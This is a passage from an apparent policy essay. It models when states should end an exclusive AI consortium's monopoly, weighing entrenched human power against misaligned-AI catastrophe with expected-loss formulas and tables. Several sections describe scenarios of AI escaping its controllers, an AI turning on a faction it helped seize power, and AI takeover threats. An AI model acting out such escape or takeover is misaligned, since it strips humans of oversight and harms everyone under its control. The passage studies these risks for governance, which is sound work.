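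Seizing power also selects for worse people. The optimist thinks fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most others, but he expects such people to be more common among the powerful. A faction that had deceived inspectors and seized a treaty organisation would not be representative of humanity. Even if its members did improve, that might take centuries, and billions of people would live under them in the meantime.

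Secure power might well make some rulers kinder, and the pessimist has no good evidence against that. But the evidence is far too weak to justify planning around a 90% success rate. Even the optimist would prefer that nobody build superintelligence until people understand it better. He favours concentrated control partly because he fears wide access would let more people create a misaligned system, and says he would otherwise be undecided.

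### Value lost over the long run

Life under permanent rulers could be a great loss even if it were comfortable. Hadshar describes a future in which a benevolent dictator keeps everyone rich. Almost nobody would have a say in decisions about their own society, fewer ways of life would survive, and the dictator's moral mistakes might become permanent. She asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or Victorians as permanent policy. A ruler who sincerely wanted to find out what was right might encourage more moral reflection than the world would otherwise have, though that reflection would draw on a narrow range of experience.

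How much such a future loses depends on one's values. Someone who cares only about welfare may think it loses little, while someone who values self-government in itself may think it loses most of what matters. An invented calculation shows how much this affects *r*. In it, a flourishing, free future is a loss of 0 and extinction is a loss of 100. Prosperous but unfree rule loses 20, a frozen and unjust society 60, mass killing 100, and lasting deliberate cruelty 300, since many people would consider it worse than extinction.

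| View of entrenched rule | Prosperous | Frozen and unjust | Mass killing | Lasting cruelty | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 90% | 5% | 4% | 1% | 28 |
| Mixed | 40% | 40% | 15% | 5% | 62 |
| Pessimistic | 10% | 40% | 40% | 10% | 96 |

If control by a misaligned AI would lose 90 on average, *r* is about 0.3 on the optimistic view, 0.7 on the mixed view and 1.1 on the pessimistic view. Someone who shared Davidson's hopes for AI values might put the loss from misalignment at 60, which would raise the three ratios to about 0.5, 1.0 and 1.6.

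On the mixed view, lasting cruelty has a probability of only 5% but accounts for nearly a quarter of the average loss. The optimist's 1 to 10% chance of horrible outcomes would make a large difference to *r* if those outcomes were several times worse than extinction. He and the pessimist could therefore agree that most rulers would be decent and still disagree about whether entrenchment was an acceptable risk.

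A value of *r* somewhat below 1 seems most reasonable. Misaligned AI is likely to kill more people and leave less room for recovery, but entrenched rule could be nearly as bad on average, and its possible outcomes include some of the worst of all. Hadshar takes a similar view in a note to her profile, saying it is not obvious that either human or AI concentration of power is much worse than the other. Justifying a standard that treats entrenchment as a minor side effect, with an *r* of 0.1 or less, would require much better evidence for the optimistic view than anyone has produced.

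### A consortium of democracies compared with a single ruler

Most of these arguments concern one person or a tiny group. Entrenched power should be less harmful in the hands of a consortium run by elected governments, mainly because a group is less likely to carry out one member's worst wishes. Suppose a board has nine members, each with an independent 5% chance of being cruel, and needs a majority to act. The chance of a cruel majority is about 0.003%, compared with 5% for a single ruler. The real difference would be smaller, because allies choose one another and cruel people may work harder to get onto the board, but it would still be large.

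Elections also make policies easier to reverse, and a dictator's subjects have no comparable mechanism. Voters can replace a government, the new government can appoint new board members, and the new board can abandon its predecessor's policies.

Voting does much less to correct prejudices that all the members share. If the consortium's AI served the citizens of the member states, people elsewhere would fall outside its alignment target, in Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung's sense, and would be the most exposed. Democracies have often treated their own citizens well while ruling badly over people who could not vote, as Belgium did in the Congo. Entrenchment by a consortium of rich democracies might be mild for a resident of Paris but severe for a resident of Lagos, so an estimate of its severity based only on members' views would be too low.

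The member states might not stay democratic either. Hadshar points out that governments currently have a selfish reason to look after their people, because healthy and contented workers pay more taxes. If AI companies supplied most of the revenue, that reason would disappear, and elections might come too slowly to influence events. One commenter on Davidson's essay is not even confident that it would be good for the US government to control the world through AGI. A consortium that included China would also include a major government whose citizens could not vote it out.

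For these reasons, states should not use one value of *r* for every kind of entrenchment. A council of democracies that refused to give up its monopoly might deserve a value of 0.3, and a faction that had seized the council's AI might deserve 1. If a third of entrenchments were of the second kind, the average would be about 0.5. The milder kind could also turn into the worse one if a faction later seized the council.

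### When both happen

A monopolist can deploy a misaligned AI as easily as a company can, and an entrenched monopolist may be worse at noticing the misalignment. Suppose a faction uses the consortium's AI to take control, then removes the inspectors and researchers who might expose the faction. Five years later, the AI starts to pursue aims the faction never gave it. The people who could have recognised the problem are gone, no other developer has a system that could check the AI, and the faction dismisses outside warnings as attempts to weaken it.

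Partial alignment makes this sequence plausible, because an AI could be obedient enough to help a faction win but not reliable enough to remain under its control. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that some forms of alignment might barely reduce the risk of an AI takeover while greatly increasing the risk of misuse. They also distinguish static alignment, in which the AI's goals match its owners' goals today, from dynamic alignment, in which the AI stays aligned as those goals change. A system with only static alignment might serve the faction during the takeover and then work against it once the faction's goals changed.

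An estimate of the severity of entrenchment should include this added danger. Let *q* be the chance that an entrenched regime later loses control to its AI. The adjusted ratio is:

*r*′ = (1 − *q*) × *r* + *q*

If *r* is 0.5 and *q* is 20%, *r*′ is 0.6. The adjustment is larger for people who think human rule would be mild. If *r* is 0.1, the same 20% chance raises the ratio to 0.28. States that use the adjusted ratio should leave these later AI takeovers out of their separate estimate of misalignment risk, or they will count the same catastrophe twice.

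### How likely each outcome is

Forecasts of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put this at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if AI progressed slowly, and at 1% by 2030 if progress by then was rapid. These estimates cover every kind of AI-related catastrophe, including deliberate attacks by people, but exclude a takeover that kills few people.

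Other groups are far more worried. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction, depending on how the question was worded. In February 2026, 59 people about to attend a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%. People who choose to work on these risks are likely to give high estimates, and the summit survey did not separate misaligned AI from other causes.

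The largest recent source on the risk from concentrated power is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the judgements of 272 experts. They gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, lists five risks that the experts still put above 10% even if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. The five include the centralisation of power but not AI systems pursuing unintended goals.

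The study defined the risk as power and resources concentrating in certain groups, with an unfair distribution of benefits and more inequality. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or the collapse of something like democratic norms. A few companies could do $100 billion of damage without gaining dominance that nobody could reverse, so the 10% figure is not the chance of entrenchment.

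No survey or forecast appears to give a separate probability for permanent human dominance through AI, and none covers an exclusive consortium. The summit survey comes closest to showing how experts compare the two dangers. In it, 43 of the 59 respondents wanted the field to put more resources into AI-enabled human takeover, while on average respondents leaned slightly towards putting fewer into misaligned AI takeover. But the question was about where extra effort would help most, and people may favour a neglected problem without thinking it more likely.

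The existing forecasts also estimate the chance of disaster by a certain year in the world as it is. States deciding whether to extend a monopoly would instead need the chance that power becomes entrenched during the next year if exclusivity continues, and the chance that opening now leads to a misalignment catastrophe. Forecasters could start estimating both for a specified treaty before anyone signed it. Their first estimates would be little more than informed guesses, but states could compare them across groups and revise them as evidence came in.

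## Calculating how much alignment evidence to require

States can express an exit standard as the highest probability of a misalignment catastrophe they would accept on the day they let others develop frontier AI again. The right number depends on how bad a misalignment catastrophe and entrenched power would each be, how likely entrenchment is in each further year of monopoly, and how quickly alignment research is reducing the risk of catastrophe. Nobody has measured these inputs for a consortium, so the values below are illustrative. The calculation still shows which inputs matter most and what someone who proposes a given standard has to believe about them.

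### When one more year would settle the question

Suppose a decisive experiment will finish in a year. Let *p* be the probability that alignment is already solved, *M* the loss from a misalignment catastrophe and *E* the loss from entrenchment, so *E*/*M* is the severity ratio discussed above. Let *h*, the entrenchment hazard, be the probability per year that power becomes entrenched while exclusivity lasts.

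Assume that opening with alignment unsolved always ends in catastrophe. If the states open now, their expected loss is (1 − *p*)*M*. If they wait for the result, they avoid that mistake but run a year's risk of entrenchment, which costs *hE* in expectation. They should open now only if:

(1 − *p*)*M* ≤ *hE*, which means *p* ≥ 1 − *hE*/*M*

If the two outcomes are equally bad, the states need to be 99% sure that alignment is solved when *h* is 1%, and 95% sure when *h* is 5%.

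These standards are strict because they assume that one more year of testing would reveal any flaw, and few experiments are that good. If another year had only a one-in-five chance of exposing a flaw that earlier tests had missed, waiting would prevent a fifth as many catastrophes. The states could then open at about 95% confidence even with a hazard of 1%.

### Option value when both mistakes are permanent

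Option value is economists' term for the benefit of keeping a choice open. The classic treatment is *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher 1974). *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein 2008) describes Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could preserve or open to loggers. If they preserve the forest now, they can still log it next year, but they cannot restore it once it is cleared. If they expect to learn more about the costs and benefits, it is worth giving up something to wait, even if logging looks slightly better today.

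The OECD defines the narrower term quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn, and opening frontier development can meet all three conditions. Suppose the states are 90% sure that alignment is solved, entrenched power and misaligned AI would each cause a loss of 100, and waiting a year carries a 1% risk of entrenched power. Opening now has an expected loss of 10. Waiting a year has an expected loss of about 11 if the states learn nothing, but 1 if they learn whether alignment is solved. The information is worth about 10 and waiting for it adds an expected loss of 1, so the states should wait. If the risk of entrenched power were 12%, waiting would have an expected loss of 12 even if they learned the answer, so they should open now.

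The forest example assumes that preservation keeps every option open. Preserving a monopoly may not, because the consortium could become too strong for anyone to end it. *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2001) gives an example in which a government can spend $2 billion now on a policy to stop some pollution, or decide in ten years, when it will know how harmful the pollution is. It cannot recover the money once spent. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis favours acting now, with a net benefit of $0.5 billion, but waiting is $87 million better because the government might learn that it need not spend the money. If the pollution decays at 1% a year instead of 2%, the damage is harder to undo, and acting now is $162 million better than waiting. Both the spending and the pollution damage are hard to reverse, and a modest change in one of them changes the decision.

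Precaution alone cannot settle such a choice. Sunstein's earlier article, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), recommends paying to keep open the option of preventing irreversible harm later, and taking special precautions against the worst case. By 2008, however, Sunstein was stressing that every course of action may risk irreversible harm. A country that burns less fossil fuel to protect the climate may come to rely more on nuclear power, which also carries irreversible risks, so a precautionary principle can forbid the same measures it demands. Precaution against misaligned AI would extend the consortium's monopoly, while precaution against entrenched power would end it. States therefore have to compare how large and how likely the two harms are.

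Ending the monopoly also differs from developing the forest in how information arrives. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone developed the land. Some facts about alignment, such as whether a method works on systems the consortium did not build, may come to light only when several developers use the method, however long the decision is delayed.

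*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns about a risky technology both by waiting and by scaling it up, but cannot scale it back down. The regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what the firm wants. The paper proves that an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period that the regulator revises as evidence arrives, gives the best worst-case guarantee. Of the policies that achieve this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to follow later. The model does not include the danger of entrenchment, but it suggests that states could learn more from a small, controlled opening than from another year of complete closure, provided that a failure during the opening would be survivable.

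### When the risk falls gradually

Alignment research will probably reduce the danger gradually over many years. Let *q* be the residual misalignment risk, the probability that opening on a given date leads to a misalignment catastrophe. If there is a 10% chance that alignment is unsolved, and a 50% chance that opening in that case would lead to catastrophe, *q* is 5%. Suppose *q* starts at *q*₀ and falls at a continuous rate of *k* a year. If *k* is 25%, about 78% of the initial risk remains after one year.

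If the states open after *t* years, their expected loss is:

(1 − e^(−*ht*))*E* + e^(−*ht*)*qM*, where *q* = *q*₀e^(−*kt*)

The first term is the chance that power becomes entrenched before the opening, multiplied by the loss from entrenchment. The second is the chance of reaching the opening date without entrenchment, multiplied by the expected loss from misalignment on that date.

The best date is the one at which a little more waiting stops paying. Over a short further wait, research reduces the expected loss from misalignment at a rate of *kqM* a year. Entrenchment adds to the expected loss at a rate of *h*(*E* − *qM*) a year. The subtraction is there because a world that is already entrenched will not go on to face the risk of opening. Setting the two rates equal gives the exit standard:

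*q*\* = *hE* / (*M*(*h* + *k*))

The states should wait until the risk falls to *q*\*, then open. The risk takes ln(*q*₀/*q*\*)/*k* years to fall from *q*₀ to *q*\*. If *q*₀ is already below *q*\*, they should open immediately.

The table starts with a risk of 30%, so opening at once has an expected loss of 30% of *M*.

| Entrenchment hazard *h* | Rate of alignment progress *k* | *E*/*M* | Risk accepted at opening | Years of waiting | Expected loss, as a share of *M* |
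|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25% | 1 | 3.8% | 8.2 | 11% |
| 5% | 25% | 1 | 17% | 2.4 | 26% |
| 1% | 5% | 1 | 17% | 11.8 | 26% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.5 | 1.9% | 11.0 | 7% |

In the second and third rows, the states accept a 17% risk of misalignment because a safer opening would add more expected harm from entrenchment than it would remove from misalignment. No safety agency would license an aircraft at that level of risk, but a stricter standard here would make the expected outcome worse. Someone who finds 17% unacceptable would do better to look for ways to lower the entrenchment hazard or speed up the research.

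In the first row, moving the opening date by a few years changes the expected loss only slightly. Opening after five or twelve years instead of 8.2 raises it from about 11% to 13%, so states can avoid the worst mistakes without precise inputs.

### Slow research justifies a looser standard

Under the formula, slower alignment research lowers the standard of evidence to require, because each year of research adds less safety for the same risk of entrenchment. The effect on the length of the wait is more complicated, as the next table shows for a hazard of 1% and equally bad outcomes.

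| Rate of alignment progress *k* | Risk accepted at opening | Years of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 29% | 2.0 |
| 5% | 17% | 11.8 |
| 10% | 9% | 11.9 |
| 25% | 3.8% | 8.2 |
| 100% | 1.0% | 3.4 |

The states wait longest when research moves at an intermediate speed. If research is very fast, the risk soon falls to a low level and they can open, while very slow research means waiting achieves so little that they should open almost at once.

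If research stopped completely, waiting would only add entrenchment risk. The states should then open immediately if *qM* is smaller than *E*, and never open otherwise. With a misalignment risk of 30%, they should open if entrenchment is half as bad as misalignment, but stay closed if it is only a fifth as bad. Staying closed forever means accepting entrenchment eventually, since a 1% annual risk compounds to 63% over a century.

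A consortium that wants to keep its monopoly has an incentive to say that its research is going well but is not quite finished, because that is its best argument for an extension. States should therefore compare the progress it promised at the last review with what it has achieved since.

#### What near-certainty assumes

Suppose a treaty requires 99.9% confidence that opening will not cause a catastrophe. With *k* at 25% and the two outcomes equally bad, that standard is right only if the entrenchment hazard is about 0.025% a year, or one in 4,000. Anyone who proposes this standard must believe that a body with the world's only frontier AI could keep its monopoly for decades with almost no risk of abusing it.

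Reaching 99.9% confidence would take nearly 23 years. If the true hazard were 1%, the chance of entrenchment during that time would be about 20%, and the expected loss would be almost twice as large as under the best standard. If the hazard were 5%, the chance would be 68%, far worse than the 30% risk of opening on the first day.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) calls for a global halt until people have a deep scientific understanding of AI, arguing that humanity would probably lose if it had to face the dangers soon. It counts the lock-in of bad values among those dangers. If everyone halted, no organisation would have a growing lead in AI, so the entrenchment hazard could be much lower than under a consortium, although the enforcers might still abuse their powers. A very strict standard of evidence could therefore make sense for a global halt without making sense for a consortium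 that keeps building frontier systems.

### What other work on optimal timing adds

The formula is a version of one in Binder's 2021 paper *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which weighs the risk of deploying superintelligence against the background risk of extinction from other causes, such as nuclear war or bioweapons, that superintelligence could help to prevent. In this model, humanity should deploy when the relative yearly gain in the chance of a safe deployment equals the background extinction rate. If that rate is 0.1% a year and the deployment risk falls by 10% a year, humanity should accept a deployment risk of about 1%.

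Binder also notes that a selfish actor would accept more danger than is best for humanity. A government that fears its own destruction counts a higher background hazard than the world as a whole faces. Similarly, a state with no seat on the consortium's board has more to lose from entrenchment than a leading member, so the two could agree on every fact about the AI and still want different exit standards.

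Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the most discussed recent work, compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and aligned superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would lengthen the average life even with a 97% chance of killing everyone. When the initial risk is high, waiting for safer systems is usually better than launching at once, but in most of the paper's scenarios the best delay is a few years at most.

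In his basic timing model, the cost of waiting is ordinary mortality. It gives a risk at launch of:

(*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*)

Here *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, *m*₁ is the lower rate afterwards, and *k* is again the rate of safety progress. With Bostrom's death rates of 2.5% and 0.07% and a *k* of 25%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 8.8%. He too finds that very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an earlier launch.

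Bostrom's figures do not carry over directly, because his launch brings the benefits of superintelligence into existence. A consortium could develop medicines and share them while keeping its monopoly, and people would then not have to die waiting for it to end. If it withheld benefits, or if competition would have produced more of them, each year of exclusivity would have an extra cost. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a model of when to release open-weight AI, includes a yearly cost of delay alongside the harm before and after release. If *D* is such a cost, the exit standard becomes:

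*q*\* = (*hE* + *D*) / (*M*(*h* + *k*))

If delay caused a loss of 0.5% of *M* a year, the acceptable risk in the first row of the earlier table would rise from 3.8% to 5.8%.

Bostrom considers only the interests of people alive today. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. Someone who gives great weight to future generations would consider a few years' delay trivial compared with a permanent catastrophe, and would reject the high risks that Bostrom's analysis allows. But entrenchment could also harm future generations for a very long time, so giving them great weight nearly removes the harm of delay from the calculation but does not remove *hE*.

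#### From a date to a policy

Bostrom's later models drop the assumption of steady progress. He expects safety research to speed up when researchers first have a system capable of AGI to study, and to slow down as they use up the easier improvements. The exit standard depends on the rate of progress expected from now on. Suppose the risk falls by 25% a year until it reaches 10%, after about four and a half years, and by only 5% a year after that. When progress slows, the acceptable risk rises from 3.8% to 17%. The remaining 10% risk is now below that limit, so the states should open as soon as they recognise the slowdown. If they expect another breakthrough soon, they should wait for it.

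He also adds safety tests. In this model, researchers repeat a test each time they cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20% risk of catastrophe fails the test 20% of the time. Such tests can distinguish terrible systems from passable ones, but not reliably a 10% risk from a 20% risk. They still lead to a better outcome than a launch date fixed in advance, because the decision-maker can launch early after a run of passes and delay after failures.

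An exit standard for the consortium should likewise set a level of risk and let the evidence determine the date, but that date may never come. Bostrom warns that people may keep postponing a frightening decision for reasons that seem good each time. Competition would normally stop this, but he is more concerned about it when a single dominant actor or an international body has wide discretion over timing.

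### Misalignment inside the consortium

So far the model has treated the consortium's own AI as harmless until others start to build frontier systems. In fact the consortium's AI could escape control while the monopoly lasts. Let *r* now stand for the yearly risk of such a catastrophe. Waiting then has two costs, and the exit standard becomes:

*q*\* = (*hE* + *rM*) / (*M*(*h* + *r* + *k*))

If *h* and *r* are both 1%, *k* is 25% and the outcomes are equally bad, the acceptable risk rises from 3.8% to 7.4%, and the best time to open moves from 8.2 years to 5.6 years.

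That probably overstates the change, because the research that makes opening safer should also make the consortium's own systems safer. If *r* starts at 1% a year and falls in step with *q*, the standard is only 4.4%, after 7.7 years.

How much alignment evidence to require depends heavily on what the consortium does while the evidence is being gathered. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) separates the risk of running an existing model, which accumulates over time, from the risk of training a stronger one, which accumulates with each gain in capability. During a pause, only the risk from running the existing model accumulates. Another month of pause is worthwhile if it reduces the risk of all later development by more than the risk of running the current model for that month.

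Gan calibrates his model to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In its worked example, going at full speed from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at almost everything takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. A consortium that raced through that stage would have an *r* far above 1%. Under the formula, such a high *r* could be a reason to open, but the consortium could also slow down, which would be much safer than bringing in more racers. States should therefore not relax the exit standard to compensate for a risk the consortium could avoid.

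In the fitted model, each month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, a *k* of about 103% a year. At that rate, with *h* at 1% and no risk inside the consortium, the exit standard would be just under 1%, and the states would reach it from 30% in a little over three years. But this value of *k* depends on the forecasters' guess that outside risk assessments and a government cap on risk could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan converts that guess into a rate of progress by treating these rules as a 12-month pause, which is his own assumption. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms.

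Because of this uncertainty, Gan warns that it may be impossible to keep a promise of both a maximum risk and a deadline. In his scenario, researchers have 30 months to cut the danger of the final model about 57-fold, which takes at least 17 months if they use all the available computing power. If research is less than 57% as productive as he assumes, no rule can meet both limits. A consortium treaty could have the same problem. Cutting the misalignment risk from 30% to 1% within ten years requires a *k* of at least 34%. If research went more slowly, the states would have to either miss the deadline or accept a higher risk, and the treaty should specify which.

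Under his most successful policy, which a developer without rivals would be free to follow, the laboratory spends a year on safety research alone. By then it has far more chips, and it resumes development with a small share of them and puts the rest into safety. The chance of catastrophe falls to 8% even if research is only 69% as productive as the calibration implies. The policy works less well if lessons from weak models do not transfer to stronger ones. If half of that knowledge became useless along the way and stronger models made research three times as productive, the best time to start a year-long pause would be nine months into development rather than at the beginning.

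### When the hazard rises or the ban weakens

The model's least realistic assumption is that the entrenchment hazard stays constant. The consortium's lead may grow every year, and its overseers may become less able to check it. Suppose the hazard starts at 1% and rises by half a percentage point a year. The states should then end the monopoly after about four years, at a misalignment risk of 11%, instead of after 8.2 years, at 3.8%. A treaty that set its standard based on the first year's hazard would keep the monopoly about twice as long as it should.

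The hazard could also fall if governments learned to control the consortium better, and they could then tighten the standard. Either way, they need to re-estimate the hazard at each review.

The ban may also become harder to maintain. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause between a leading developer and a follower that would initially need 12 months to catch up. After two years in which both sides comply, the follower would need less than six months. Unlike developers in a mutual pause, an exclusive consortium can keep advancing, but a secret project outside it would also benefit from cheaper computing power.

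The threat of a sudden collapse lowers the standard of evidence only if a collapse would be more dangerous than an orderly opening on the same day. Otherwise, the states would lose nothing by having waited until then. A collapse would probably be more dangerous, because developers would rush to get ahead before anyone restored the ban. If there were a 5% yearly chance of collapse and a collapse doubled the misalignment risk, the acceptable risk in the first example would rise from 3.8% to 4.8%.

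### When the evidence is wrong

A panel cannot observe *q* directly and has to estimate it, often from evidence supplied by people who want a particular verdict. The next table shows the effect of a tenfold error in that estimate, assuming *k* is 25% and the two outcomes are equally bad. A panel that underestimates the risk tenfold opens on the first day, and one that overestimates it tenfold waits about nine years too long.

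| Entrenchment hazard | Loss with accurate estimates | Loss if the panel is too optimistic | Loss if the panel is too pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11% | 30% | 16% |
| 5% | 26% | 30% | 45% |

Optimism does more damage than pessimism when the hazard is low, so the states should then build in a margin of safety against it, but the reverse is true when the hazard is high. The usual advice to err on the side of caution about AI is therefore sound only if the monopoly is fairly safe. Smaller errors matter much less. With a hazard of 1%, an estimate that is off by a factor of two in either direction adds only about one percentage point to the expected loss.

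Some of the risk may come from flaws that no test could reveal. Suppose these flaws account for 3 percentage points of the original 30%, and research can reduce only the rest. With a hazard of 1%, the acceptable total risk rises to 6.7%, and the best opening date barely changes, at 7.9 years. Waiting cannot remove the permanent part of the risk, so that part is not a reason to wait, but it is a reason to invest in ways of containing a failure.

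### When people disagree about the inputs

People who disagree about severity will want different standards. The optimistic, mixed and pessimistic views of entrenched rule considered earlier gave severity ratios of about 0.3, 0.7 and 1.1. With *h* at 1% and *k* at 25%, the acceptable risks are 1.2%, 2.7% and 4.2%, and the waits range from 13 years down to just under 8. *M* is also disputed. *The standard case for delaying AI* argues that an AI civilisation could still create vast moral value after a takeover. Anyone who accepts this should use a smaller *M*, which loosens the standard.

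The entrenchment hazard matters more. If the two outcomes are equally bad and the hazard could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5% a year, the acceptable risk ranges from 0.4% to 17%. The forecasts described earlier cannot narrow this range much.

States that cannot agree on the hazard could choose a date by minimax regret. For each date, they would calculate how much worse it is than the best date under each plausible hazard, then choose the date whose largest shortfall is smallest. For hazards between 0.1% and 5%, they would end the monopoly after about six years, when the misalignment risk has fallen to 6.6%. The expected loss is then never more than about five percentage points above the lowest achievable. The result still depends on the range of hazards considered, so people who wanted a longer monopoly would argue that 5% is implausibly high, and their opponents would argue for 10%.

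### When opening does not end the danger

The model assumes that the entrenchment risk disappears on the day the states open frontier development. But as the catch-up example showed, a consortium with a large lead would still pose that risk after the ban ended.

Suppose the consortium's lead is large enough that power has a 20% chance of becoming entrenched even after an opening. If the lead is fixed, there is more reason to be patient about alignment, because opening now removes only part of the danger. The acceptable risk in the first example falls from 3.8% to 3.1%. But if the lead keeps growing, and that chance rises by one percentage point with each year of exclusivity, the acceptable risk rises to 6.9%, which favors opening sooner. States could avoid much of this dilemma by making sure that others would be able to compete effectively after an opening.

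They could also achieve more by changing the inputs than by adjusting the standard. For a given starting risk and severity ratio, the smallest achievable expected loss depends only on *k*/*h*, so cutting the entrenchment hazard to a fifth helps exactly as much as making alignment research five times as fast. With *k* at 25%, cutting *h* from 5% to 1% reduces the expected loss from 26% to 11%. Cutting the hazard may also be easier than speeding up the research. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that social measures have more influence over the misuse of AI than over a sudden takeover by a misaligned system, and governments can decide who controls the consortium's chips even though they cannot order a scientific breakthrough.

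## Limiting the consortium's power while exclusivity lasts

States can reasonably demand stronger evidence of alignment if they make the monopoly less dangerous while it lasts. In the earlier example, where alignment research progressed at 25% a year, cutting the entrenchment hazard from 5% to 1% lowered the acceptable misalignment risk from 17% to 3.8%. Cutting the hazard to 0.2% would lower the acceptable risk to 0.8%. Reaching that level would take about 14.5 years, but the states' expected loss would be under 4% of the loss from a misalignment catastrophe.

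Hadshar and Davidson list several ways to give a single project less power, then ask what would concretely stop it from ignoring its checks and balances once it was hugely powerful. They had not seen a plan that came close to answering this.

To apply their question, suppose the consortium announces that it will no longer follow its charter. Its promise to publish safety reports would no longer constrain it, but a member that hosts one of its data centres could still cut off the electricity. Rules that depend on the consortium's consent may still help before then. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups notes that many people might seize power only if an easy opportunity came up, so even safeguards that can be removed could prevent most attempts.

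### Letting other firms finish and sell the models

Hadshar and Davidson suggest confining a central project to safety testing and pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. The project would share near-frontier models with many private companies, which would fine-tune them (train them further to follow instructions or do particular jobs) and compete to sell access. The project might also lose the right to make money, pay for advertising, invest in media companies or lobby politicians.

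*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar idea for an American-led project. A licensed company or public agency in each participating country would receive the model weights over a secure system, adapt them and sell access domestically.

Either arrangement would stop the consortium from becoming the world's only seller of advanced AI, which would make it harder for its members to outgrow everyone else. It would also keep skilled staff employed outside the consortium, ready to compete when the ban ended.

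The boundary would be hard to maintain, though. Much of today's alignment training happens later, so a project that stopped at pre-training would leave part of the alignment problem to companies competing for customers. If the project did the alignment training itself, it would keep all the people and tools it needed to build finished systems for its own use. The companies would also depend on it for every new model, and it could delay deliveries to those that criticised it.

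### Cheap access and older models

Hadshar and Davidson propose two further measures for an AGI project that is ahead of several competitors. The leader would have to offer cheap access to near-frontier models through an API, which lets customers send requests to a model running on its owner's computers. It would also have to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best one. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. They think measures like these, implemented well, could make a decisive strategic advantage very unlikely, although the leader would still be hugely powerful. An exclusive consortium would have no competitors to sell to, so the treaty would have to license some buyers and let them own enough chips to use what they bought.

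API access would help outsiders with medicine, cyber-defence and checking the consortium's claims, but the consortium could cut it off at any moment. It could even use access to coerce them. In Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI" plan, non-members get cheap, restricted access only while they are in good standing, and the project decides which countries qualify. A country that relied on the models would hesitate to accuse the project of wrongdoing.

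Outsiders who buy weights can keep them. They would be less than two years of ordinary progress behind the consortium, compared with ten years in the earlier catch-up example. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, and better algorithms shorten this further.

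The consortium could still stop selling, and the buyers' models would then quickly become outdated. Ansari also describes ways to add capability without a larger training run, such as giving a model more computing power when it answers. If the consortium kept such methods for itself, it could obey the tenfold rule and still sell a model much further behind its own than the rule suggests.

### What sharing costs

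Selling model weights limits the consortium's power because it cannot take them back, but this also makes selling them a serious danger. A buyer could train away the safeguards, and a thief would need to break into only the least secure buyer. If five buyers each had an independent 5% chance a year of losing the weights, the chance that at least one would lose them in a given year would be about 23%. Wide sharing could also make a later shutdown impossible. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists an open question about how far models could spread before the world could no longer switch them off.

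The results below assume that sharing cuts the risk of entrenchment from 3% to 1% a year but adds a yearly risk of catastrophe from the shared models. They also assume that the two outcomes are equally bad and that alignment research proceeds at the same rate.

| Yearly catastrophe risk added by sharing | Expected loss with sharing | Expected loss without sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 15% | 21% |
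| 2% | 21% | 21% |
| 4% | 26% | 21% |

If entrenchment is only half as bad as misalignment, sharing stops being worthwhile at an added risk of just under 1%.

States can reduce this drawback by deciding who gets access to each capability separately. Forethought's coup study recommends sharing help with strategy widely, because it is mostly beneficial and is dangerous if only one group has it. Cyber capabilities would go first to people who protect critical systems, and the ability to do AI research would go to the project's employees and auditors. Military capabilities would not be shared widely, and several government bodies would oversee them. The study strongly advises against letting any single actor keep a dangerous capability to itself.

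Sharing older models might also give the states evidence they need before opening the frontier, because companies that adapted those models would learn whether the consortium's alignment methods still worked outside the consortium.

### Banning only the most dangerous work

A narrower ban would leave outsiders less far behind. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes giving an international project a monopoly only on training runs that are both very large and aimed at a dangerous capability. The main such capability is automating AI research or chip design, and others include designing engineered pathogens. Companies could keep building powerful systems for forecasting, policy analysis or cancer screening.

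Only a few companies can afford training runs above the threshold, so inspectors could supervise them closely. They could test a model's capabilities at intervals during training, or work inside the company. Companies would also have less reason to cheat, since they could still make large profits legally.

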